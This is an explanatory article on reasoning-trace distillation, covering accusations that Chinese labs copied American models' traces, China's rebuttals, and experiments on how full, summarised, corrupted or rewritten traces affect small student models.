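Reasoning traces were an explicit target in several of these cases. Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had used Claude's traces to fine-tune its Qwen models, and Infobae reports a similar allegation about Zhipu's GLM models. But the totals also include other material. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million exchanges, was interested in coding and the use of software tools.

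On 30 September, OpenAI published its own accusation, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes a July effort to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days and later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation. The attempts did not necessarily succeed.

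Some of the copying that the agencies allege involved Claude 3.7, whose thinking Anthropic displayed. But by the campaigns reported for May to July 2026, Anthropic had stopped showing the full traces of its leading models, and OpenAI had never shown users those of its own. Hiding the traces did not end the attempts, but it may make copying slower and more expensive. OpenAI has also strengthened its protections. In its internal tests, attempts to recover earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

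Some defences could affect honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' responses to make them less useful as training data. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions for a legitimate experiment could look suspicious and might get worse answers without knowing it.

### The replies, and what remains in dispute

China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' advisory within a day, calling the accusations baseless in fact and law. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies that learn from Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests,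 objected to terms of service that exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures.

The foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that this did not address the specific allegations, which neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had rebutted as of 10 September. In July, however, Moonshot had denied an earlier suspicion that it created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The agencies maintain that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

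The charge of double standards has some merit. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation from closed models a long-standing grey area. He describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo as distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones. Nemotron is an imperfect comparison because some Chinese developers invite distillation. DeepSeek, for example, told people to distil R1 freely. A closer parallel is the American company xAI, which Lambert notes turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI.

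Chinese state media, including Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the advisory offered no evidence. The advisory does name specific companies and models, but some of its details are puzzling. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI distributes for free.

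Anthropic and OpenAI know their own traffic better than anyone else, so their counts deserve weight. But they also compete with the companies they accuse, and both gain if governments treat copying as a security threat. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't inspect the accounts and requests behind them.

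Even accurate counts would not show how much the accused companies gained, because an exchange may be a single question or one step in a long programming task, and a million of them might teach a model a lot or very little. Anthropic believes that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend significantly on capabilities taken from American models, while Beijing credits its own industry. A controlled comparison of students trained with and without the traces would be more informative. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own results were mixed, since after further training the student that had seen exact traces stayed ahead only at the highest computing budget tested.

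## How much a full trace adds when a small model is trained

The best-known distillation projects showed that small models trained on traces can do very well, but left open how much of the improvement would have come from training on good answers alone. Newer experiments have begun to separate the effect of the traces from that of the answers.

### How trace distillation works

A team usually starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. It has the teacher attempt each problem, often several times, and saves everything the teacher writes. It then throws away the attempts that end in a wrong answer and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

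Repeated attempts help with hard problems. If the teacher solves a problem a quarter of the time, four attempts have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of including at least one correct answer. A problem the teacher never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the set favours problems the teacher can already solve. The check also often covers only the final answer, so, like the reward in reinforcement learning, it accepts a shop-price trace that contains a wrong step but still ends at 66.

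Fine-tuning then makes the remaining texts more probable. For a question x, a trace with tokens z_1, z_2 and so on, and an answer with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise the negative log-probability of every token:

L(θ) = − Σ_i log p_θ(z_i | x, z_1 … z_(i−1)) − Σ_j log p_θ(y_j | x, z, y_1 … y_(j−1))

The first sum runs over the trace and the second over the answer. The question appears only as context, so the student isn't trained to write questions. A token to which the student assigns 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it assigns 1% adds 4.6, so training concentrates on the tokens to which the student gives low probability. Answer-only training drops the first sum and removes the trace, z, from the second, so the student must predict the answer directly from the question.

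A correct trace for the shop-price problem might read: "The price is 80 with 25% off. 25% of 80 is 20. 80 − 20 = 60. Tax is 10% of 60, which is 6. 60 + 6 = 66." If each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark counts as one token, the trace has 39 tokens and the answer, "The final price is 66.", has six. The student learns from 45 predictions with the trace and six without it, and only one of those six, the number 66, depends on the arithmetic.

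The difficulty of each prediction matters as well as the number of predictions. Suppose, using invented figures, that before training the student gives 66 a probability of 2% when it must answer immediately. The loss on that token is 3.9, but the example doesn't show how to reach the number. With the trace, the student might give 20 a probability of 50% after reading "25% of 80 is", and each of the three later results 90%. The chance of getting all four right is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%. The student's largest loss is now on the percentage, which is the step it needs to practise.

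In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured a sample of reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1. The traces averaged about 6,131 tokens, while another model's summaries of them averaged about 432. A small model trained on the full traces therefore sees roughly 14 times as many reasoning tokens as one trained on the summaries, but not 14 times as much information, because much of a long trace is repetition and backtracking.

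Full traces take a lot of compute to train on, and students trained on them learn to write long outputs. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large open-weight models write about 283,000 correct traces each, and had other models shorten these to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length. Compression cut training tokens to 12–30% of the original number and made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. The students' outputs became 3 to 19 times shorter.

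Even so, a trace teaches a student model more efficiently than reinforcement learning, where the student may write thousands of tokens and get a single reward at the end. Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines attributes much of distillation's efficiency to its feedback on every token (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025).

### From short rationales to R1 and s1

Before reasoning models were sold, researchers distilled reasoning by training small models on short explanations, often called rationales, that ordinary large models wrote when prompted. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL on rationales from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. T5 XXL's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose from 8.11% to 21.99%.

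A year later, Hsieh and colleagues reported in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) that a T5 model with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on one benchmark using only 80% of the available training data. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model struggled to match PaLM even with all of the data. Because they trained the model to produce the answer and the rationale as two separate tasks, it could answer without writing a rationale, and training on rationales still improved its answers.

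DeepSeek worked on a far larger scale in January 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes around 800,000 worked solutions from R1, including false starts, which DeepSeek filtered for correctness and readability. DeepSeek reports that about 600,000 of the examples involved reasoning and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The company used them for plain supervised fine-tuning of six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

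DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to see whether a smaller model could do as well by trial and error. The averages given earlier for this model and the distilled one cover four benchmarks, on which the results differ widely.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Distillation from R1 into the 32B model |
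|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Both models scored close to the maximum on MATH-500, so their scores could not differ much. On the competition problems, they differed by more than 25 points.

The distilled model's advantage came partly from work that DeepSeek had already done on R1, a model about 20 times the size. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *RL backlog*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The same post suggests why reinforcement learning is harder with small models. Larger models may retain more rare behaviours from their original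 training, which reinforcement learning can then draw out.

Imitating a style of reasoning also has limited benefits for a student. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) distinguished the teacher's patterns of reasoning from any new knowledge in its traces. Students that received only the patterns improved on easier questions but got worse on the hardest ones. This complicates the earlier explanation that distillation expands what a model can do by bringing in new patterns.

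The s1 project, from Stanford University and Ai2, is the best-known example of getting strong results from very few traces. The researchers selected 1,000 of nearly 60,000 questions and answers for difficulty, variety and quality, with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. According to The Decoder's *Getting the right data and telling it to 'wait' turns an LLM*, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Training on the complete set, 59 times larger, brought no improvement. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or by only one of the criteria, made results up to 30% worse.

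The thousand examples probably taught the model to work through problems at length using mathematics it had already learned, since so few can't have taught a model of that size much new mathematics. Part of s1's success came from budget forcing, a technique applied after training. When the model tried to stop early, the researchers added the word "Wait", which often made it check its work and sometimes correct it. The comparison with OpenAI's o1-preview therefore doesn't measure the value of the 1,000 traces alone.

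### Traces against answers alone

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained students with and without the reasoning. The students were agents that complete tasks on websites by clicking links and filling in forms. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, invented 3,000 tasks on six self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a copy of Wikipedia, and then attempted them. The same model, run separately as a judge, checked each attempt using hints about what a successful result should look like, and 2,322 attempts passed.

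An attempt took seven steps on average. Each step became a training example in which the student was given the page and learned to write the teacher's reasoning followed by its action. The main student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on 381 WebArena tasks, which used the same six sites but were written by other people and were new to the student.

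| Training data for the 9B student | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| 2,322 successful attempts, reasoning removed | 33.6% |
| 715 successful attempts with reasoning | 37.0% |
| 2,999 attempts with reasoning, not filtered for success | 37.0% |
| 2,322 successful attempts with reasoning | 41.5% |

The untrained student completed 118 tasks, the student trained on actions alone 128, and the student trained with reasoning 158. The ten extra tasks from actions alone could easily be luck. The further 30 from adding reasoning, three quarters of the total gain, are harder to attribute to luck, at about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. More data did not make up for missing reasoning, since training on 715 attempts with reasoning helped more than training on 2,322 without it.

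The full recipe also raised the score of a student with 4 billion parameters from 24.1% to 35.2%, and of one with 2 billion from 3.1% to 9.2%. The 9B student improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on simple tasks on a business platform it had not been trained on. But Lù and Reddy tested the effect of removing the reasoning only for the 9B model on WebArena, so how much the reasoning contributed to these other gains is unknown.

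The experiment also leaves open how the reasoning helped. Reasoning made up about half of the text in the teacher's responses, so removing it halved the text the student learned to write. It presumably also changed what the student did during the test, since a student trained only on actions is unlikely to write out reasoning before it clicks. Some of the 30 tasks may come from better training, and some from the extra computation that writing out steps allows. The difference matters for explaining what students learn from reasoning, though not for someone who just wants a capable small model, since both benefits come with the trace. The 2023 experiment with separate rationales suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from training itself.

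The reasoning in these examples probably wasn't Gemini's raw trace, either. Google's API had stopped returning raw thoughts long before, so the text was presumably either summaries or reasoning that Gemini wrote in its visible response. It was fairly brief, at about 1,000 characters per step. The result is therefore strong evidence that a student model learns more from actions with reasoning than from actions alone, but much weaker evidence that it needs the raw traces that closed developers hide.

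*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) addresses the same problem by using a teacher model whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so one model can supply examples with and without reasoning for the same questions. Students trained with reasoning generally did better, sometimes matching much larger students trained without it. The benefit grew with the size of the student and was clearest on open-ended and reasoning-heavy tasks. Training without reasoning still took less compute to reach a given level of performance, which matters when the aim is a model for a phone.

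Practitioners have reached a similar view. Nvidia ran a contest in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the same open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, at puzzles that require finding a hidden rule. Nvidia's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes plain question-answer pairs as less useful training data than traces that someone has checked and, where necessary, repaired. The winning team trained on synthetic problems with traces generated by solvers, programs written to work out the puzzles. The teams differed in many other ways, so the contest shows which approaches worked but doesn't isolate how much the traces added.

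### Full traces against summaries

Most closed developers already offer reasoning summaries, so full disclosure would add only the difference between the summary and the raw text. OpenAI studied this difference in an internal experiment it described on 20 November 2026. It trained two students from the same pretrained model. One learned from what users can normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools), while the other had access to the teacher's exact traces.

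To test its worry about cyber attacks, OpenAI took the teacher's examples from programming and defensive security. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), these examples included traces from a teacher at the level of Astra, OpenAI's leading model. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks.

OpenAI then gave the students further reinforcement learning, and here the accounts of its results differ.

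| Account | Advantage of exact traces after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* | Present, with no mention of the inference budget |
| Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* | Present "at higher inference budgets" |
| OKDIARIO | Present only at the largest budget tested; the other student won with less |

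An inference budget is the amount of computation a trained model may use on a problem. The Asianet Newsable and OKDIARIO accounts are consistent, although only OKDIARIO mentions that the order was reversed at lower budgets. O'Shei, a blogger who opposes hiding traces, seems to have shortened the result. The advantage was probably limited to higher budgets, but neither outlet gives its size, and it is unclear whether it held at one budget or several.

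The habits a student learns from copying thousands of raw traces, such as exploring, backtracking and double-checking, could explain such a reversal. They help when the student has plenty of computation, but with little it may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Reinforcement learning could also contribute by giving the student trained on summaries a chance to develop longer reasoning of its own where that earns a reward. Comparing the two students' output lengths at each budget would help to test this explanation.

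If the pattern holds more generally, it would weaken one of the arguments for disclosure. Chen and colleagues want traces for training small models that people can run on their own devices, but phones have tight inference budgets. A team that can use reinforcement learning might therefore do better with summaries, while one limited to fine-tuning would still have reason to prefer full traces, because exact traces generally did better in the fine-tuning comparison.

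OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that the effect partly disappears after more training, which makes the result easier to believe. The experiment covered only one field, and outsiders can't repeat it with OpenAI's traces.

Hiding the trace also withholds only part of the benefit, since students can learn well from reconstructed traces, as Zhang and colleagues found.

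### What a closed developer's traces add to the open ones

The s1 team trained a strong model on 1,000 raw reasoning traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google's API still returned at the time. This is a real example of the benefit that advocates of disclosure have in mind. But the team soon replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions and released the resulting model, s1.1, as an improvement on the original. R1 was a stronger model than Gemini, so the improvement is weak evidence about open and closed models in general. It does show that an open-weight release can quickly make a closed developer's traces unnecessary.

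Many teacher models can now supply ordinary reasoning traces. Griot and colleagues used two, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which together produced well over half a million correct traces. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can generate more on the problems they care about, without depending on what a company decides to display.

Open weights also allow on-policy distillation, which can't be done from displayed text alone. In the version Lu describes, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes. The scoring requires the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's tokens, which anyone running an open-weight model can compute. A closed model's trace in a chat window contains only the tokens that model generated.

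A less capable model can also be the better teacher. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to teach. It receives a question with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Its reward depends on how well the explanation helps a student model understand the solution. On competition and graduate-level problems, student models did better with its unedited explanations than with existing methods that collect and clean up traces from far larger models. The explanations were effective even though they were written by a model that already had the solution, and so do not record how anyone found it.

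A closed model's traces should be most useful on problems that open models cannot solve. The usual procedure keeps only attempts with correct answers, so a training set built with a weaker teacher lacks worked solutions that a stronger one could supply. The finding by Kim and colleagues also suggests this, since traces that add new knowledge help more than those that only demonstrate a style. If a closed company opened its traces, a small-model developer would probably notice little difference in school mathematics. The difference could be considerable for finding flaws in large programs, which is also why OpenAI chose that field to study the dangers.

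No experiment described so far measures this extra value directly. OpenAI compared training on its teacher's exact traces with training on the same teacher's visible output, but a student could also learn from that output combined with traces from elsewhere. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 ICML paper, notes that studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning or distillation does more for reasoning, which makes it hard to say where the value of a frontier model's traces comes from. Training a third student on traces from the best open-weight model for the same tasks would show how much of OpenAI's measured advantage depends on its own traces. Giving vetted researchers access would be enough to run that test.

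## Which traces small models learn from and which set them back

Training on the longest and most careful traces from the strongest teacher available would be a mistake for many small models. Researchers have corrupted traces, swapped them between problems, shortened them and rewritten them, and the small models' scores often had little to do with how good the reasoning would look to a person.

### Corrupted traces

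In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model. They damaged these solutions in several ways and fine-tuned a fresh copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version.

| Training traces | Average score on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
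| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers did surprisingly little harm, lowering the student's score by 3.2 points. About three quarters of that loss came from one competition, AIME 2024, where the student solved 9 of 30 problems instead of 12. The traces probably still contained many sound steps, since a solution can go wrong near the end.

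The result for random digits is plausible even though the damaged traces could include lines such as "1 + 1 = 3". If random digits from 0 to 9 replace 70% of the originals, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. A student that learned these frequencies exactly would still rank the correct digit first. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student can't learn which is correct, which may be why its score collapsed. By the same logic, one trace that gives 25% of 80 as 25 should do little damage if most of the other traces get their percentages right.

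Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit. The student trained on shuffled steps still wrote at length, but more than 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting the steps was worse. The traces in this experiment came with a clean, step-by-step write-up of the solution, and a student trained on the write-up alone scored lower than it had before training. This supports the case for showing traces, because the write-up could not replace the exploration and backtracking that came before it.

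### Traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and gave student models traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed the cells it considered and ruled out. A* follows fixed rules, so a program could check every step of a model's trace.

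Three models each trained on 500,000 mazes. The first trained on only the correct paths, the second on the correct paths with their A* traces, and the third on the correct paths with traces from unrelated mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the model without traces solved 10.0%, the model with correct traces 79.9%, and the model with unrelated traces 83.3%, though none of the third model's traces was valid. The gap between the last two was much wider with a different type of maze, where the model with correct traces solved 56.2% and the model with unrelated traces 89.1%.

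Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of traces matters more than their meaning. When they swapped the traces of only some examples, accuracy fell at first, then rose again as they swapped a larger share. Alternatively, writing any orderly text may help by giving a model more computation before it answers.

Foreign traces helped the maze models, although foreign steps hurt the Qwen student. This may be because the Qwen student learned from traces stitched together from many different problems, while each maze trace was an orderly record of one search. The maze models were tiny and had been trained on nothing else, which limits how far the result applies to language models. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters.

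Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths further weakened the connection between traces and answers. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of the second maze type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Good for training, hard to read

Kambhampati, whose sceptical view of traces came up earlier, co-authored the maze study. He also co-authored *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), which directly compares the training value of traces with their readability. The researchers fine-tuned four student models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 3,798 questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time.

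Each student learned from one of four kinds of text: R1's traces, summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, explanations GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or correct traces from a program that picked out the relevant facts. R1's traces produced the most accurate student in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The program's traces did worse than any of the texts based on R1.

Separate groups of 25 people then rated five examples of one kind on a five-point scale.

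| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The traces that worked best for training were the hardest to read, while the clearest were among the worst. Evidence that full traces help train good small models is therefore not evidence that users will gain anything from reading them.

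The experiment doesn't show that clarity itself harms training. The program's traces only extracted facts, so they probably also gave the student much less text to learn from. Bhambri and colleagues also limited training examples to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of R1's longer traces. The ratings measure how clear people found a trace, not whether it helped them catch a mistake.

### Strong teachers and small students

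The 32-billion-parameter student that coped with corrupted digits is far too large to run on a phone. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) report that much smaller students can struggle even with flawless traces. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores across five benchmarks.

One comparison took its long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and its short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. Another used ordinary Qwen models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters as teachers. The scores below are for the Qwen students.

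| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Long traces began to help once students had somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Llama students began to benefit at a similar size. Teacher size mattered less for small students, and the larger teacher was clearly worse only for the very smallest.

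Part of the drop in scores from long traces may come from how Li and colleagues tested the students. Each student always chose the most probable next token, and models that reason at length tend to get stuck repeating themselves under this rule. For that reason, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided the rule in *Through the Valley* and averaged several varied attempts at each problem. They still found that long traces could make small models worse.

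They also varied the amount of training, using R1's traces for between 8,000 and about 220,000 mathematics problems. After 8,000 traces, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 24% to about 6%, and after all 220,000 it had recovered only to 15%. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 14% and ended at 11%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly passed its original score after 32,000 traces. A 14-billion-parameter model dipped from 50% to 45% after 8,000 traces but reached 66% after 32,000.

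These results help explain how s1, with 32 billion parameters, could gain so much from 1,000 traces. DeepSeek's smallest student had only 1.5 billion parameters, but it learned from around 800,000 examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that such models have less trouble with long traces.

### Why long reasoning goes wrong

Small models seem to pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen students paused to reconsider in about 75% of their responses, up from under 5%. For the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without such a pause.

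Longer responses leave more room for mistakes. Suppose a student gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects an error. The chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. With p = 0.98, that chance is about 82% for 10 steps and 30% for 60. In real reasoning, checking can help a student recover from mistakes, but only if the student checks well enough to make up for the extra steps.

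To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues gave the models arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which required almost no mathematical knowledge. After training on 8,000 traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote about 3,600 tokens per answer, up from 600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. A smaller student often wrote "wait" and restated equations, but it kept making similar slips. With more training traces, the models' checks became more useful and their answers shorter.

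In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in the weights of students with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments that can be compared and edited afterwards.

On a mathematics test, the student models trained on long reasoning averaged 13.9%, down from 26.9% before training. Kim and colleagues then removed a group of directions shared by the adjustments. Words such as "wait" dropped from 22.0 to 0.6 per thousand, and accuracy recovered to 24.7%, which suggests that the students had learned a style of reasoning that did not help them.

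The experiment gives weaker evidence about exactly where that style is stored, because in many cases removing the strongest directions in the adjustments, or random ones of similar weight, worked nearly as well. The training sets were also small, with about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, all of which a teacher giving short answers could solve. These students may have been in the same drop in performance that larger models recovered from with more data.

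### Shortening a trace without losing the lesson

Small models can learn more from a mix of short and long traces than from short traces alone. Li and colleagues got their best results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student by mixing one long trace with every four short ones. The student averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% when it was trained only on short traces.

Griot and colleagues, by contrast, had other models condense the traces and found that full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student they tested. A student with only 0.8 billion parameters, trained through LoRA, scored 52.8% with full traces and 50.6% with condensed ones. With all parameters trained, a 9-billion-parameter student dropped from 86.6% to 83.4% when it learned from condensed traces, and a 20-billion-parameter student dropped from 81.5% to 76.9%.

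The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Griot and colleagues used nearly 40 times as many examples as Li and colleagues, so their smallest student was trained on far more long reasoning. Their questions were also different, and many were medical multiple-choice questions.

The way a trace is shortened also matters. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% when trained on condensed traces but 41.7% when trained on traces cut off at the same length. Raw traces often reach the useful part late, so cutting them off can remove it. The shop-price trace, for example, might stop at "The price is 80 with 25% off. 25% of" and jump straight to 66. A rewritten version could say "80 × 0.75 = 60, and 60 × 1.10 = 66", which is just as short but still shows the calculation. The gap closed for some larger students, perhaps because they could fill in more of the missing steps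 themselves.

Even a careful rewrite of a trace loses some useful content. Among the larger student models, condensed traces lowered scores most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points in one set of comparisons. Griot and colleagues point out that medical reasoning is full of drug names and doses, with little repetition that a model can safely remove.

Some recent frontier models already write tersely. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models could use GPT-6 Astra's compact reasoning with little apparent loss, while weaker models sometimes missed an answer that the reasoning already contained.

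### Rewriting a trace for a particular student

A rewrite can also start from the student's own work. In REDIST, the method in *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the student first attempts each question four times. A somewhat larger model then revises a correct attempt or uses the known answer to repair a failed one. Finally, an untrained copy of the student reads the question, the evidence and each candidate trace. The trace that makes the correct answer most probable becomes the training example.

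The main student model was Qwen3-8B, and the questions required connecting facts from several passages. The model was trained on one question set, MuSiQue, and also tested on another, 2Wiki. The scores measure how often its answers exactly matched the correct ones.

| What the student learned from | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Correct answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
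| Its own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| New traces written without seeing its attempt | 55.4% | 48.3% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Training on answers alone worked well for the kind of question the student had practised but lowered the student's score on the new test. REDIST improved both scores. The comparison with freshly written traces is the most informative, because the rewriting model had the same evidence and the same access to the answers in both cases. Without the student's own attempt to work from, the score on 2Wiki fell by 20.3 points.

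A likely reason is that fine-tuning concentrates on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and unfamiliar wording contains many of them, whether or not they matter to the reasoning. If an edited version of the student's own attempt keeps most of the familiar wording, more of the training can go into the steps that were wrong or missing.

Here too, the larger helper model did not produce the better student. The main results used Qwen3-14B to rewrite the attempts. A Gemma model with 26 billion parameters repaired slightly more of them, but the resulting student scored only 62.4% on 2Wiki. This weakens the case for opening closed models' traces, at least for tasks like these. REDIST needed questions with known answers, the supporting passages and an open-weight model of modest size, but no traces from closed models. The method may be harder to apply where there is no reliable answer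 to check against.

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, tried a related idea on programming. Wang kept 5,000 of Claude Fable 5's responses but replaced the reasoning with new text in the style of Qwen, the student's own model family. The 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another. Its scores on general-knowledge tests did not really change.

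The first gain is six problems out of 164. With only one training run for each dataset, it could easily be luck, especially since the score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning swung from 66.5% to 33.5% and back to 64.6% during training. The second gain is more convincing because the rewritten traces were ahead at all five points where Wang measured it. But they may have been compared with summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, since Anthropic's recent models generally return summaries instead of full traces. Wang also promotes a service that supplies rewritten traces.

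A familiar style was not enough by itself either. When the same student learned from the answers and traces of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its own family, it scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. Wang thinks the quality of the teacher's answers limits how well the student can do.

### Faults that students pick up

Student models can also inherit unintended habits. Of these, the experiments measured excessive length most directly, and they did not test for the loss of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI warn about.

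In Griot and colleagues' tests, students trained on full traces hit the 8,192-token limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student was the worst affected. Although full traces generally worked better, in one comparison this student scored 58.1% on mathematics after learning from condensed traces and 45.8% after learning from full ones, because with condensed traces it finished its answers more often. A 0.8-billion-parameter student trained on condensed traces still failed to stop on 23.1% of questions.

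The very small student models that Kim and colleagues examined did worse. Their training solutions averaged between 2,100 and 3,100 tokens, but the students wrote between 2,800 and 7,000. Between 14% and 80% of the responses got stuck in a loop, depending on the student and teacher.

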